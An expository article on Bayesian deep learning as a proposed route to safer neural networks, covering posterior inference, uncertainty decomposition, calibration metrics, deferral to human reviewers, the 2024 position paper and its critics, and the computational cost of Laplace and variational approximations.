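# Bayesian deep learning as a proposed answer to the privacy, ethical and safety problems of deep learning

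## Bayesian neural networks and calibrated uncertainty

Bayesian deep learning uses Bayesian inference to represent uncertainty in deep neural networks. Bayesian inference expresses beliefs as probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule as data come in. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a deep network stacks many layers of them. Ordinary training looks for one good value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights and makes predictions by averaging over many plausible sets of weights.

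A Bayesian neural network could, in principle, give a low-confidence answer wherever its training data leave the question open, whereas ordinary networks are often wrong with high confidence. But having a probability distribution does not guarantee that it matches the world. *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) argues that better Bayesian methods could overcome many of deep learning's present problems, including several that affect safety. Other researchers think the methods require too much computation, or that tools requiring less do the same job.

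The idea of Bayesian neural networks dates from the 1990s. David MacKay worked on Gaussian approximations to the distribution over weights in 1992. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, credits Radford Neal's 1996 work with treating the weights as random variables.

### From one weight setting to many

Suppose a network is trained on data D to sort images into class A and class B. For any particular setting θ of all its weights, the network computes p(y | x, θ), the probability of each label y given an input x.

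Training starts from a random θ and lowers a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct labels. At each step, the training algorithm moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) describe the goal as finding the single vector of weights with the lowest average loss on the training data. Statisticians call this vector a point estimate. It doesn't show how many other settings would have fitted D about as well. A large network usually has a great many such settings, and their predictions for a new image can differ even when they match on every training image.

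Bayes' theorem supplies that record:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The term p(θ) is the prior, the distribution over weights that the modeller assumes before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the labels in D. The denominator, p(D), is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The left side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. A weight setting has high posterior probability if it was plausible under the prior and fits the data well.

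Priors on weights can look arbitrary. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses a prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. This prior encodes little beyond a preference for small weights. For ImageNet, a far larger collection, the benchmark centres the prior on the weights of an already trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which encodes a strong belief that good weights lie close to those of the trained network.

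Papamarkou and colleagues show in an appendix that one can usually read an ordinary network's training loss as −log p(D | θ), and the customary penalty on large weights as −log p(θ). Minimising their sum maximises the posterior. The ordinary network therefore already has an implicit prior and likelihood, but training keeps only a single set of weights, at or near a peak of the posterior, and discards the rest of the distribution.

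A Bayesian network keeps the rest and uses it to predict. Its predictive distribution is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The integral averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network, so every practical method uses approximate inference, which replaces the exact posterior with something computable. A common method is to draw a finite number of weight settings from an approximate posterior and average their predictions; the *probly* benchmark draws 100.

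### A worked example

Suppose only three weight settings were possible, and after training they had the posterior probabilities below. The last column gives the entropy of each setting's prediction, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

| Weight setting | Posterior probability | Probability of class A | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.199 |
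| 2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.325 |

Ordinary training, if it went well, would find setting 1 and give class A a probability of 0.95. The predictive distribution averages over the three settings and gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.675. Both predict class A, so accuracy on this image is the same. But a user who proceeds automatically above 0.9 and consults an expert below it would proceed at 0.95 and consult the expert at 0.675.

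Averaging does not always lower confidence. If all three settings gave class A a probability of 0.95, the average would also be 0.95. If the most probable setting were the least confident one, the average could be higher than the point estimate. The average differs from the point estimate only to the extent that the other plausible settings give different predictions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a dispute

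A predicted probability of 0.675 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred image on which even a perfect model could do no better. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when there is too little training data to decide between models that would each be fairly sure. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, the uncertainty about rain is aleatoric. If the forecaster's best estimate is 20% but rests on very little data, the doubt about the 20% is epistemic.

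The most popular way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty uses entropy, which for probabilities p is −Σ p ln p, measured in nats. For two classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 0.693, when each has half. The averaged prediction of 0.675 has an entropy of 0.631 nats, which is the total uncertainty. The average of the three settings' entropies, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is 0.366 nats and counts as the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.264 nats, calculated before rounding, counts as epistemic and comes entirely from disagreement between the settings. If all three had given class A a probability of 0.675, the averaged prediction and the total uncertainty would be the same, but the epistemic part would be zero.

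The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much, on average, seeing the true label would narrow down the weights. This makes it attractive for deciding which examples are worth labelling.

Researchers dispute how well the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe the two parts of the split. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use these two words for several different quantities. The aleatoric figure is the current model's estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, though people often take it to be that uncertainty itself. With limited data, the estimate can be far off. In the worked example, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.199 nats if unlimited data eventually singled out setting 1, 0.673 for setting 2 and 0.325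 for setting 3. The aleatoric figure of 0.366 is the model's own average over these outcomes and equals none of them. If the truth lies outside the three settings, the list of outcomes is itself wrong.

Their replacement defines uncertainty in terms of a decision. Someone must choose an action, and a loss function assigns a loss to each action under each outcome. Uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action, given current beliefs. If the action is a single-number guess and the loss is its squared error, uncertainty equals the variance; if the action is a full set of probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, it equals the entropy. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty from gathering a specified further batch of data in a specified way.

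Whether more data would reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on how the data are gathered. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Inputs come in two types, 0 and 1. Every training example has type 0, and its label is a separate, independent coin flip. The label of a type 1 input equals the hidden coin. The uncertainty about that label is ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and all of it is epistemic by the mutual-information measure. A million more training examples of type 0 would not reduce it, but a single example of type 1 would remove it. The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data would reduce, therefore contradicts the textbook measure unless one specifies where the data come from.

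Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for the two estimates, according to a critical review in ICLR Blogposts, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*. Estimates this closely correlated probably don't measure two separate things. The terms are still useful for stating what someone hopes to measure, but an estimate labelled "epistemic" needs its own test against outcomes.

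### Calibration and its measures

The predictive distribution as a whole also has to be checked against actual outcomes. Bayes' theorem guarantees that the posterior follows from the prior, the likelihood and the data. If the prior and the likelihood were correct, predictions averaged over the posterior would match real frequencies in the long run. But nobody knows that they are correct for a neural network, and a prior over millions of weights is hard to check by inspection. Bickford Smith and colleagues write that uncertainty "alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model".

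Uncertainty estimates are usually compared by their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a system that looks for retinal disease in eye scans. If the system is calibrated, eight out of ten scans that it rates as 80% likely to show disease do show it. Formally, for every confidence level c, a fraction c of the predictions made with confidence c must be correct.

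Real test sets are finite, and few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (size of bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 80% of those are right. Forty have a confidence of 0.65, and 60% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

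ECE is easy to read but has known faults, one of which is that its value depends on the choice of bins. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads and gets an ECE of about 0.104 with five equal-width bins. Recalculating with ten bins gives about 0.176 for the same predictions. A similar problem affects large test sets, because most of a modern network's predictions fall into the few highest-confidence bins. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

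A more serious fault is that a perfectly calibrated model can be useless. In a clinic where 30 of every 100 patients have a retinal disease, a model could ignore the scans and give every patient a 30% chance of disease. Its most likely label would always be "healthy", with confidence 0.70, and that label would be right 70% of the time, so its ECE would be zero. Yet its predictions wouldn't help a doctor tell one patient from another. A second model, which uses the scans, might give 20 of the patients a 90% chance of disease, of whom 18 have it, and the other 80 a 15% chance, of whom 12 have it. Its ECE would also be zero, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions and doesn't measure how well those groups separate the sick from the well.

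Log-likelihood does distinguish between the two models. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, averaged over the test set. Zero is perfect, and more negative scores are worse. The lazy model averages −0.611 per patient and the scan-reading model −0.403. Many papers flip the sign and report negative log-likelihood, so that lower is better.

Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. If 70% of images like the one in the three-setting example belong to class A, reporting 0.70 would score −0.611 on average. The Bayesian average of 0.675 would score −0.612, and the point estimate of 0.95 would score −0.935 because it loses nearly 3 nats on each of the 30% of images that are not in class A. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that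 ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which is why the lazy model can get a perfect result. They also note that log-likelihood can overemphasize very small probabilities. A model that gives 0.001 to something that then happens loses 6.9 nats on that one case. Many studies add the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that uses the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome and penalizes such misses less.

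### Distribution shift

All of these measures are averages over a collection of cases, so their values depend on which cases are included. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) shows this in its notation by defining calibration with respect to a distribution of inputs and labels and writing that distribution as a subscript on the ECE. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a snowy Boston winter.

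A shift in the mix of patients alone can break a model's calibration. Suppose that, of the 80 patients whom the scan-reading model put at 15%, 40 are under sixty, with a true disease rate of 5%, and 40 are over sixty, with a true rate of 25%. The model is exactly right on average because its overestimate for the younger patients cancels its underestimate for the older ones. At a clinic where nearly all the patients are over sixty, it still gives such patients 15%, but about 25% of them are ill.

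Other shifts bring inputs unlike anything in the training data, which is a harder problem. An ordinary classifier has to divide a total probability of one among the labels it has. Rudner and Toner give the example of a model that reads handwritten zip codes and is shown a squashed bug on the page. It must still divide its probability among the ten digits. Adding a "none of the above" label would require training examples of everything that might turn up, which nobody has. The training loss also covers only the training data, so it does little to constrain the network's outputs on inputs far from that data. Consistent with this, Ovadia and colleagues found that adjusting a model's confidence on held-out familiar data gave good calibration on more data of the same kind but did not guarantee it on shifted data.

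Averaging over weights should help here. Weight settings that fit the training data equally well give similar predictions on that data but can differ elsewhere, so their disagreement should grow with distance from the data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates the desired behaviour with a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Outside that range, the model's predictions leave the curve and their standard deviation grows. A Bayesian classifier shown the squashed bug must still divide its probability among the ten digits, but it can do so evenly.

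The disagreement doesn't grow automatically, though. Rudner and Toner observe that exact Bayesian inference would represent the model's uncertainty accurately, but that the approximations used in practice lose this guarantee. Even exact inference gives only the uncertainty implied by the prior, and far from the data, predictions depend mostly on the prior. In Young's hidden-coin construction, the prediction for a type 1 input stays at the prior probability of heads, however many type 0 training examples arrive. A prior of one half gives a reasonable prediction, but with a prior of 0.99, the model remains 99% confident in the wrong answer if the coin landed tails, even though it applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

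## The case that Bayesian methods would make deep learning safer

In May 2016 a driver died in a car running an assisted-driving system, the first death of its kind, after the software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal (2017) open *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with this crash and with an image classifier that labelled two African Americans as gorillas. They argue that if both systems had assigned high uncertainty to their wrong answers, the systems might have made better decisions and probably avoided disaster. Kendall and Gal did not test this on either system. Their experiments were on labelling the pixels of an image and estimating depth, where modelling uncertainty improved performance by 1–3%.

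In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also from 2017, McAllister, Gal and colleagues explain how estimating uncertainty could prevent a crash. A self-driving car's software is a pipeline in which one component perceives the scene, another predicts what other vehicles will do, and another decides how to drive. In their hypothetical example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the road and the perception component misses its flashing indicator. An ordinary neural network passes on "not signalling" as a fact, so the later components receive no sign that the car might turn. A Bayesian neural network might make the same mistake, but it would pass on a probability, and the decision component could brake because a turn was still possible. McAllister and colleagues also warn that existing approximations can understate a model's uncertainty, and that nobody yet knew how such errors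 would add up along a pipeline.

Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, gives a more theoretical argument. Wilson argues that networks are overconfident largely because ordinary training puts all the probability on one weight setting, so even a rough approximation of the posterior that spreads the probability out should do better. Wilson also counts deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starts, as approximately Bayesian. Ensembles had beaten several explicitly Bayesian methods in tests, and if ensembles are Bayesian, those results support the case for Bayesian methods.

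### The 2024 position paper

Papamarkou, Wilson and 23 colleagues presented a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They end with a much broader claim than the earlier papers made, that Bayesian deep learning can overcome many of deep learning's "persistent ethical, privacy, and safety issues". They identify the computation it requires as the main obstacle.

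Their opening example is a chemistry question they put to two chatbots in January 2024. They asked whether "osmium tetroxide" was the systematic name of OS(=O)(=O)O, which is sulfuric acid written as text, and how confident the chatbots were. Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, accepted the wrong name with 100% confidence, and Llama 2 70B accepted it with 90%.

This is a clear case of overconfidence, but it is based on one question, which the authors did not ask a Bayesian model. The percentages are also part of the text that the chatbots wrote, so they need not match any probability that the networks computed. Averaging over weights changes the computed probabilities, but it might not change the percentages that a chatbot writes.

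Papamarkou and colleagues list four strengths of Bayesian deep learning, and most of the safety argument rests on one of them, uncertainty estimates. If a model reports high uncertainty on ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs, a hospital, for instance, can send those cases to a doctor. Another strength is data efficiency. A prior can supply knowledge that a model would otherwise have to learn from examples, and uncertainty estimates can help choose which new examples to label. This could matter for safety because dangerous situations are often rare in training data.

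The paper also credits Bayesian models with adapting well to new domains. Yesterday's posterior becomes today's prior:

p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) p(θ | D₁)

In the example with three weight settings, suppose someone checks the image and finds that it belongs to class B. The settings had posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and had given class B probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90. Multiplying each setting's two probabilities together and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives new posterior probabilities of 0.08, 0.37 and 0.55. One surprising label has reduced the probability of the setting that ordinary training would have kept from 0.5 to 0.08, without any retraining.

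The last strength on the list is averaging over whole network designs as well as weights, so that a poor choice of design does less damage. According to Wilson's paper, however, Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the candidate models is correct, and it puts nearly all the probability on one of them as data accumulate. If the truth is a combination of candidates, the average can get worse with more data.

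### Claimed advantages over other methods

Papamarkou and colleagues give several reasons to prefer Bayesian methods to other ways of estimating uncertainty. Engineers usually tune settings such as the penalty on large weights by trial and error, and putting a prior on those settings can reduce this work. With small datasets, a prior can express expert knowledge about the task. Bayesian methods also suit decisions in which some errors are much more serious than others. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that some non-Bayesian methods can handle such decisions too, but say that uncertainty estimates add the option of postponing the decision until more data arrive.

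Their remaining reason is a reply to conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to turn any model's outputs into sets with guaranteed average coverage. A conformal method might give each patient a short list of diagnoses and guarantee that, on average, 90% of the lists contain the right one. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Patients who arrive at one clinic over a few months may come close to meeting this condition, but hourly readings from a single patient don't, because each reading depends on the one before. A Bayesian model can represent that dependence by linking the readings through a latent variable, an unobserved quantity such as the patient's underlying condition.

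The reply is correct about the assumption behind the standard guarantee. But somebody has to choose the latent variables, and a Bayesian model with the wrong ones has no guarantee either. Papamarkou and colleagues write that conformal prediction gives well-calibrated uncertainties, and they hope to see it combined with Bayesian methods.

### Judging models by decisions

Vincent Fortuin, another co-author, later explained the reasons for writing the paper in a Neptune blog article, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2025). The field's annual symposium was attracting fewer junior researchers, and many students seemed unaware of basic problems in current practice. Fortuin's main complaint is that researchers rank models by predictive accuracy, when the decisions those predictions lead to are what matter in use.

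Fortuin illustrates this with a commuter who has 30 minutes to get to work and three tools for predicting travel times, in minutes:

| | City | Highway | Forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 35 | 25 | 43 |
| Tool B | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| Tool C | 25 ± 8 | 27 ± 2 | 37 ± 4 |
| Actual time | 32 | 25 | 35 |

Only the highway gets the commuter there on time. Tool B has a smaller average squared error than Tool A (21.7 against 24.3), but a commuter who trusts it drives through the city and arrives late. Tool C also predicts that the city route is fastest, but it gives a range of 17 to 33 minutes for the city and 25 to 29 for the highway, so a commuter who wants to be sure of arriving on time takes the highway.

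The example is a good argument for judging models by the decisions they lead to, but a weaker one for Bayesian methods. Any technique that produced the same ranges would have helped as much, and Tool A leads to the right route without any ranges.

### The deferral rule

The safety argument is that Bayesian averaging should give calibrated probabilities of error. A system that uses them to decide when to act more cautiously or pass a risky case to a human should then make fewer harmful errors. In an interview published as Helmholtz Munich's *Building Reliable AI*, Fortuin describes a medical system that is given an unusual patient's case, finds few similar cases in its training data and leaves the decision to an experienced clinician.

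Deferral means passing a case to a human when the model's uncertainty is too high. The threshold depends on the costs of errors and reviews. Suppose an error costs $100, a human review costs $5, and the reviewer is always right. If the model's chance of error is p, letting it act alone costs $100p on average. Review is cheaper when p is above 5%, so the system should defer in those cases. For other costs, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

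The rule can only use the chance of error that the model reports, which may differ from the true one:

| Reported chance of error | True chance of error | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | Defer | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 10% | Act alone | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 2% | Defer | 5 | 2 |
| 2% | 4% | Act alone | 4 | 4 |

The overconfident model in the second row doubles the cost. The underconfident model in the third row leads to an unnecessary review. The model in the last row is wrong by a factor of two, but the error makes no difference because 2% and 4% are on the same side of the threshold.

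Averaging could reduce the expected loss for the image with three weight settings. The point estimate gave a 5% chance of error, which is not above the threshold, so the system would act alone, whereas the Bayesian average of 32.5% would make it defer. If 30% of such images belong to class B, the expected loss is 30 for acting alone and 5 for deferring.

The calibration that the rule needs is harder to check when errors cost more. If an error costs 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold drops to 0.05%. At that rate, 10,000 test predictions would contain about five errors, too few to distinguish a well-calibrated model from one that is off by a factor of two.

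### Where the argument can fail

Bayesian inference gives calibrated probabilities only under certain conditions. At a 2024 seminar, the statistician Jeremias Knoblauch listed three assumptions behind traditional Bayesian methods: the model is well specified, the prior captures real beliefs, and the computation is feasible. All three assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

Papamarkou and colleagues discuss the cold posterior effect. Bayesian networks often predict better after someone raises the posterior to a power greater than one, which concentrates it on the most probable weight settings. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities in the three-setting example would raise the averaged prediction from 0.675 to 0.778. If the prior and likelihood were right and the computation exact, the unaltered posterior would give the best predictions on average, so an improvement from altering it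 means that at least one of those conditions fails. One explanation in the paper is that the usual likelihood assumes too much noise in the labels. Fortuin wrote in 2025 that researchers now understand the effect much better. Even so, when someone chooses the power by checking predictions on held-out data, some of the calibration comes from that check rather than from Bayes' theorem.

Calibration alone also doesn't lead to good deferral, because a calibrated model can still fail to separate safe cases from risky ones, like the model that gave every patient a 30% chance of disease. Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and a deferral a loss of 5, and that half of all cases have no risk of error while the other half have an 8% risk. A model that reports a 4% risk for every case is perfectly calibrated, but it never defers, so its average loss is 4 per case. A model that can tell the halves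 apart defers the risky cases, which lowers the average loss to 2.5.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who errs in 3% of the deferred cases adds 3 to the expected loss from each review and raises the threshold for deferring from 5% to 8%. When the model has a 10% chance of error, deferring then reduces the expected loss by 2 instead of 5. Sometimes no reviewer can act in time, as at McAllister and colleagues' intersection, where the car itself must be able to take a cautious action. A car can usually brake, but other systems may have no equivalent.

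Finally, deferral only prevents harm when the model is uncertain. Papamarkou and colleagues say in a single sentence that Bayesian methods could help with hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up), adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety rules). This is plausible for hallucinations, since different weight settings may disagree about a made-up fact. It is much less clear for jailbreaking, because a model can be fully and justifiably confident that its instructions for something dangerous are correct, and a rule based on the chance of error would let the answer through.

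### Ethics and privacy in the paper

The paper's closing claim covers ethics, privacy and safety, but the paper supports the three parts of that claim very unevenly. The opening example, part of the position statement and much of the discussion of uncertainty are about safety.

Researchers can design priors that favour models with useful properties, and the paper names five, including sparsity and a high degree of fairness. An appendix gives an example about loans. A data scientist training a model to predict loan defaults looks at where its predictions are uncertain and finds that the training data under-represent some groups by age, gender or race. The uncertainty estimate only helps identify the gap, and the lender still has to decide to collect more data from those groups, which can make the predictions more accurate for them.

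Papamarkou and colleagues make no argument about privacy. They wrongly state in the closing remarks that the paper "has shown" persistent privacy issues, when neither the main sections nor the appendices discuss any. The nearest topic is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Engineers often use it to protect privacy, but the paper mentions it as an example of learning from little data. Bayesian inference is linked to privacy, because drawing weights at random from a posterior can under some conditions hide individual records, but the paper does not mention this link.

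### What supporters have said since

In November 2024, 38 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss what Bayesian methods were still useful for. Thirteen of them had co-written the position paper. In *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues report a more sober view than the position paper's. They write that Bayesian deep learning often "underdelivers" on its promise in practice, and that researchers often expect too much of it while overlooking simpler tools. These include conformal prediction, rescaling a model's confidence after training, and the bootstrap, which retrains a model on resampled versions of its data. They worry that disappointed expectations will make researchers lose faith in the approach.

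Seminar participants still considered uncertainty estimates a key advantage of Bayesian methods, but they admitted that other methods can sometimes provide them. They thought the only unique benefit was being able to update a model on new data without completely retraining it. This is a problem for the safety argument, which depends mostly on uncertainty estimates. They also called for benchmarks that score models by the results of decisions, using the costs in a real application. One example would be a test of deferral with realistic costs.

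Fortuin is more optimistic in a 2025 article, but concedes that people who believed Bayesian deep learning didn't work in practice were right "until only very recently". By this account, the safety claims of 2017 came years before methods that could fulfil them. Fortuin writes that some approximations now need only slightly more computation than ordinary training, but that designing a meaningful prior over a network's weights is still nearly impossible.

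By May 2026, part of the group had begun arguing for Bayesian methods outside the neural network itself. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* has 30 authors, eight of them from the 2024 paper. In it, Papamarkou and colleagues propose leaving large language models, the networks behind chatbots, as they are and making the controller Bayesian. The controller is the software that decides which model or tool to call next, when to stop and when to ask a human. They write that the usefulness of Bayesian methods inside the language models remains unclear. They also cite evidence that approximate Bayesian networks can fail to update consistently as data arrive, which weakens the benefit that the seminar had called unique.

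One of their examples is a system that writes computer code. Its controller estimates the probability that the code will pass its tests and updates the estimate after each message from another component. Suppose the probability is 70%, and a safety checker raises a warning. If warnings appear for 60% of failing programs and 20% of passing ones, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability to about 44%. The controller runs another check only if the expected benefit outweighs the resources the check would use. This extends the deferral rule to a series of decisions.

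A controller of this kind tracks a few quantities, such as whether the code passes, and the system can compare its probabilities with actual results. This avoids the problem of a prior over millions of weights. But the controller can become overconfident if it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a second checker uses the same underlying model as the first and repeats its warning. The probability that the code passes should stay at 44%, but a controller that treats the warnings as independent lowers it to 21%. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend giving less weight to sources that may share errors, and passing the case to a human when the controller's confidence depends on fragile evidence.

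## The cost of Bayesian inference in large networks

Few large networks use Bayesian inference, mainly because it requires too much computation. The term p(D) in Bayes' theorem is an average over every possible weight setting, and there are too many to evaluate. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 100 weights would have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰, and modern networks have millions or billions of weights. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes the problem as having too many hypotheses to score, when only a small region of them is likely to fit a large dataset well.

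Practical methods avoid computing p(D), but they have other drawbacks. A network with 8 billion weights, a modest size for a current language model, fills 32 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. A Gaussian approximation to its posterior needs a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, which records how much each weight can vary and how it varies with every other weight. The full matrix has (8 × 10⁹)² = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Because it is symmetric, only about half of them need to be stored, but they would still fill about 128 billion gigabytes. Keeping only the diagonal, which has one variance per weight, takes another 32 gigabytes. This doubles the storage of the ordinary network and loses all information about how the weights vary together.

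Predictions also take more computation. Averaging over 30 weight settings takes 30 forward passes instead of the one an ordinary network needs, and each pass is a full run of the network from input to output. A service that runs on 100 processors would need 3,000 to answer the same questions at the same speed.

In their 2024 position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues write that uncertainty estimates should require no more computation than a point estimate, and concede that otherwise it may be wiser to use the resources to improve predictions. They add that running many networks in parallel doesn't solve the problem when even leading companies are short of processors for training a single large model.

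Suppose again that an error costs $100 and a human review $5, and that a network errs in 10% of cases. Suppose also that its ordinary confidence scores can identify a fifth of the cases that contains 70% of the errors. Averaged over all cases, reviewing that fifth costs $1 and the remaining errors cost $3, for a total of $4 per case. If Bayesian uncertainty identified a fifth containing 80% of the errors, the total would fall to $3. A stronger ordinary network, whose scores still caught 70% of its errors, would also bring the total to $3 if its error rate were 6.7%. The Bayesian network is therefore the better choice only if it needs less computation than lowering the ordinary network's error rate to 6.7% would.

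Some researchers deny that Bayesian neural networks must use more computing resources than ordinary ones. Papamarkou and colleagues cite a 2021 design by Ritter and others that needs as little as a quarter of the parameters of an ordinary network. Fortuin and colleagues report that Yingzhen Li, who helped to create the design, told the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar that Bayesian networks would soon no longer always need more resources. Li also said that the theoretical savings in computing time had not yet reduced actual running time. The design saves memory by storing the weights in a compressed form. Engineers can compress ordinary networks too, so it would be fairer to compare the design with a compressed ordinary network.

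### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation begins after ordinary training has ended. It needs the trained weights θ*, the prior and the training data. Let L(θ) be the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, which is what ordinary training minimises. Close to θ*, L has roughly the shape of a bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The Hessian matrix H contains the second derivatives of L and measures how sharply L curves in each direction. If the formula were exact, the posterior would be a Gaussian centred on θ* with covariance H⁻¹. The Laplace approximation uses that Gaussian in place of the true posterior. With a single weight, the standard deviation is the distance from θ* at which L has risen by 0.5. The data determine the weight closely if that distance is 0.1 but barely constrain it if the distance is 3.

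According to Papamarkou and colleagues, the method adds no computation during training and afterwards takes about as much as a few full passes through the training data. It needs this little only if H is simplified, because the time needed to invert a full matrix grows with the cube of its size. Practitioners usually keep only the diagonal, treat each layer separately, or restrict the method to the last layer.

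The Gaussian covers only one mode, or peak, of the posterior, and a deep network's posterior has a vast number of them. Many are copies of each other, because swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. A layer of 20 units therefore has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, equivalent arrangements. Missing these copies is harmless, but missing modes that give different predictions leaves out part of the uncertainty. At Dagstuhl, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite discussed a conjecture that ordinary training may have only one minimum once such copies count as the same. If it is true, covering only one mode is less of a problem than it seems.

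Papamarkou and colleagues consider another fault of the Laplace approximation more fundamental, which is that its result depends on how one writes the network's parameters. Suppose a model has one positive parameter w, with a posterior proportional to w²e⁻ʷ. Applying the approximation to w gives an 8% probability that w is above 4, while applying it to log w, which carries the same information, gives 31%. The exact probability is 24% however one writes the parameter.

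The Gaussian can also fit badly close to θ*. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has learned to output 1 when the input is 1. Any pair with ab = 1 fits, so the good settings lie along a curve. The Laplace approximation at a = b = 1 spreads its probability along the straight line that touches the curve at that point. This line includes a = 2, b = 0, where the network outputs 0. Samples like this make the averaged predictions too uncertain.

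The usual remedy, the linearised Laplace approximation, also replaces the network with its best linear approximation around θ*. In the example this is a + b − 1, which gives the correct output of 1 at a = 2, b = 0. The Gaussian then matches the model, but the uncertainty describes the linear approximation rather than the original network.

### Variational inference and IVON

Variational inference treats the search for a posterior as an optimisation problem. The modeller chooses a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians in which all weights are independent, and training looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Computing it directly would require p(D), but there is a way round this:

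log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side doesn't depend on q, so if training raises the sum of the first two terms on the right, the last term must fall by the same amount. The first two terms are computable. One rewards distributions whose weight settings fit the data, and the other penalises distributions far from the prior. At each step, the algorithm draws weights from the current q, measures how well they fit a batch of data, and adjusts q's means and variances.

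Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight stores two numbers per weight, a mean and a variance, instead of one. Prediction still takes one forward pass for each sample of the weights. Like the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian q covers only one mode of the posterior and depends on the network's parameterization.

Assuming independence can also make q far too narrow. Suppose the true posterior for two weights is a Gaussian with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent Gaussian by the KL measure gives each weight a variance of only 0.19. The variance of their difference rises from 0.2 to 0.38, but the variance of their sum falls from 3.8 to 0.38. A prediction that depends on the sum would then appear to have about a third of its true standard deviation.

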